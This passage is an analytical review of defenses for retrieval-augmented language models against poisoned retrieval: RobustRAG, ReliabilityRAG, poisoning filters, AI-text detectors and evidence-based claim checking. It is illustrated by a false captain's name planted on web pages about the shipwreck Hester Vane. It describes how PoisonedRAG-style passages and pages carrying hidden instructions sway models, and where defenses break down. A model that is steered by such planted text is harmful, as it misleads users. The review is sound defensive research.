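Most defenses have been shown to work only against the attacks their designers tried. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, wanted a guarantee that would hold against any false text. In their method, RobustRAG, the model answers separately from each passage or small group of passages. One version counts the keywords in these answers, keeps the frequent ones, and has the model write a final answer from them without seeing the passages again. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so a single false passage has limited influence whatever it contains.

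RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news when there was no attack, about the same as an ordinary system's 69%. The researchers could prove that its answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct under any attack of the size they allowed. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and similar attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one false passage among ten, and they state that a robust answer is possible only if useful true passages outnumber false ones. There is only one useful true passage about the *Hester Vane*, so a single Garrick article breaks that condition. In their model of an attack, each false passage also pushes a genuine one out of the top *k*. This hardly matters if other passages repeat the same fact, but if the lost passage was the only one containing it, no method of combining the remaining passages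 can recover the fact.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adds search rank to the vote. The model again answers from each page separately, and another model marks every pair of answers that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict and passes only those pages to the first model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages.

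They compared the two methods on NQ questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten pages. The attack was a page, placed first or tenth, with hidden instructions to the model, but they report similar trends for pages with false statements.

| Method | No attack | Attack in first place | Attack in tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

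The "no attack" column shows how much each defense reduces accuracy when there is no attack. RobustRAG lost about six points, probably because reducing answers to keywords discards information, while ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing. Some other trials omit this useful check. But it counts wrong answers rather than discarded pages, and a question with several good pages can still be answered correctly after one is discarded.

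If the newspaper ranks fifth, behind three Garrick articles and a general page that doesn't answer the question, the largest consistent set is the three articles. ReliabilityRAG would discard the newspaper, so the model would get a more one-sided selection than it would without the defense. If there were only one Garrick article, the sets would be the same size and ReliabilityRAG would keep the higher-ranked page. The proof that the method works assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are false, or fewer than half if the system detects contradictions perfectly.

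Shen and colleagues justify using rank by arguing that search engines have resisted manipulation for decades, so an attacker will find it easier to plant a page low in the results. This is plausible for commercial searches such as "best selling sedan", but an obscure original source may also rank low. In their version for 50 pages, each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, and the system makes 40 draws. A newspaper in thirtieth place would have about an 83% chance of never being drawn, even if no page on the list were false.

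### Filters for planted text

A filter checks each page separately for signs of manipulation. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed for the texts in PoisonedRAG, which pack words from the question and the wrong answer into a short passage. A small language model answers the question from each retrieved text. The filter then counts how often words similar to those in the question and that answer occur in the text, and divides by the number of different words in the text. It removes any text that scores above a threshold.

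The researchers tested the filter on PoisonedRAG's questions and reported accuracy close to that of a system without planted texts. They acknowledge that a low threshold would remove legitimate texts, and offer a second version that combines several features to reduce this risk.

The score is high for short texts that answer the question directly, which can include good sources. Suppose the 1891 newspaper report has 60 different words, and words related to the question or answer occur nine times, giving a score of 0.15. A long fabricated article about Garrick might have 400 different words and 40 such occurrences, for a score of 0.10. A threshold between the two would remove the newspaper report and keep the fabrication. Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter on texts written to win a particular search, and a careless article about a shipwreck may not resemble them.

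### Filters for AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text seem better suited to careless articles, since a language model may have written them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, tested detectors in a simulation like the one in *Spiral of Silence*, in which models add texts to the pool for ten rounds. The detector removed suspected AI texts from the first 100 results, and the model read the best five that remained. The test used 200 questions from each of four collections, including PopQA, which has many obscure subjects.

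An existing detector wrongly flagged 7% of the human texts. Losing one original rarely matters when a subject has ten, but at that error rate a subject with just one has a 7% chance of losing its only original. This assumes that old newspaper text is no harder to classify than the texts in the test.

Detection also became harder over time. Later AI texts drew on mixtures of human and AI writing, and their word choices became more like those of human texts. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a detector on texts made from such mixtures, and it misclassified only about 0.3% of human texts. A detector trained on texts from one round later caught slightly more AI text but misclassified about 6% of human texts, so more aggressive detection would again risk mistaking originals for AI text.

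These are the results after ten rounds. The middle columns average all four collections.

| Detector | Human share of top 20 | Correct answer in top five | Correct answer in top five, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Existing detector | 56.4% | 63.1% | 52.0% |
| New detector | 96.7% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

The new detector restored nearly all the human texts to the search results, but it hardly changed how often the results contained the right answer. On PopQA, the results contained the right answer for one more question out of 200 with the new detector, and for five fewer with the existing one.

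In the second round, removing AI texts also removed some correct answers that the human texts in the top five lacked. Without a detector, 57.0% of the PopQA questions had a correct answer in the top five, compared with 55.0% with the new detector. The effect on the models' own answers to these questions was unclear. With the new detector, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 37.1% when a language model judged the answers, but fell from 55.3% to 54.7% on a test for exact matches. Huang and colleagues suggest that a future system could check the facts in AI texts and keep the accurate ones as optional references.

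This trial comes closest to measuring what matters here, because it includes obscure subjects and reports how many human-written texts the detectors wrongly removed. But it doesn't track individual originals, so it can't show how often a detector removed the only text with the right answer. A detector of AI-written text also wouldn't help if a person had invented Captain Garrick, because it would keep that person's article and remove an accurate AI-written summary of the 1891 report.

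### Penalizing claims that lack support

The remaining option is to check claims against evidence outside the page. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *GroundedGEO* that this is unavoidable, because two pages can read the same even when evidence supports only one of them. A filter that reads only the page must give both the same score.

The researchers tested the idea on 50 product searches. Each came with a packet of evidence from product listings, customer reviews and registries, and the system lowered a product's rank for every relevant claim that the packet didn't support. When the claims were labeled perfectly, products with unsupported claims reached the top three in 43% of cases, down from 65%, and no honest product lost its place. When the researchers added support for the same claims to the packet and left the product descriptions unchanged, the rate returned to 65%, so the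 system was responding to the evidence rather than to how the descriptions were written.

But none of the automatic judges that Xia and colleagues tried labeled the claims reliably enough to meet the standard the team had set in advance. The rate at which honest products wrongly lost their places also rose by 31 percentage points when the team removed some of the support for honest claims from the packets.

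That last result is the most relevant to the *Hester Vane*, although the study didn't test historical facts. Obscure facts have little outside support. If a system compares the newspaper's claim with everything else on the web, it finds no support for Tull and several pages that appear to support Garrick. A rule requiring independent confirmation would therefore penalize the true claim more than the false one. The study also measured harm to honest pages directly, which is unusual, and the increase it found suggests that other trials may be missing substantial harm.

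### Spam rules and records of origin

Search companies can filter out pages before they enter the results by enforcing rules such as Google's policy against pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings. A search engine can detect that a new site has published 10,000 articles in a week, but a model that reads five pages cannot. Such a rule could therefore remove a whole network of shipwreck articles, even if each one is well written.

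The rule wouldn't necessarily remove the Garrick articles, because it concerns quantity and purpose, not accuracy. One carelessly written article on a hobby site is neither mass-produced nor manipulative. A library that puts 50,000 newspaper pages online in a month is publishing in bulk, but to preserve them, and software that enforces the rule has to distinguish preservation from manipulation. Outsiders can't easily measure how often the software makes mistakes, because pages that a search engine removes don't appear in its results.

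Some researchers want systems to examine where pages come from before writing an answer. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes sending certain kinds of questions for extra review, mainly to catch sources with a stake in the matter that an answer might present as independent. The system would then pass, explain, exclude or further review each page. The study didn't compare answers generated with and without the review, so it offers no evidence that the review makes answers more accurate. *ProvenAI* (2026) instead traces the evidence behind a finished answer. A user could learn from such a trace that the name Garrick came from a particular website, but not where the website got it.

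A record of origin attached to the page could be more useful. If the library cryptographically signed its scan, along with the newspaper's title and the date of the issue, a system could verify that the library vouches for an account printed within days of the wreck, while the articles on the Garrick websites appeared more than a century later and cite nothing. The signature wouldn't prove that the reporter got the captain's name right, and the owner of a Garrick website could sign those articles too. The system would have to check the signature itself, because models also give weight to sources that a page only claims to have. It would also have to retrieve the scan first, and a signature wouldn't help if the scan ranked sixth and the model read only the first five pages.
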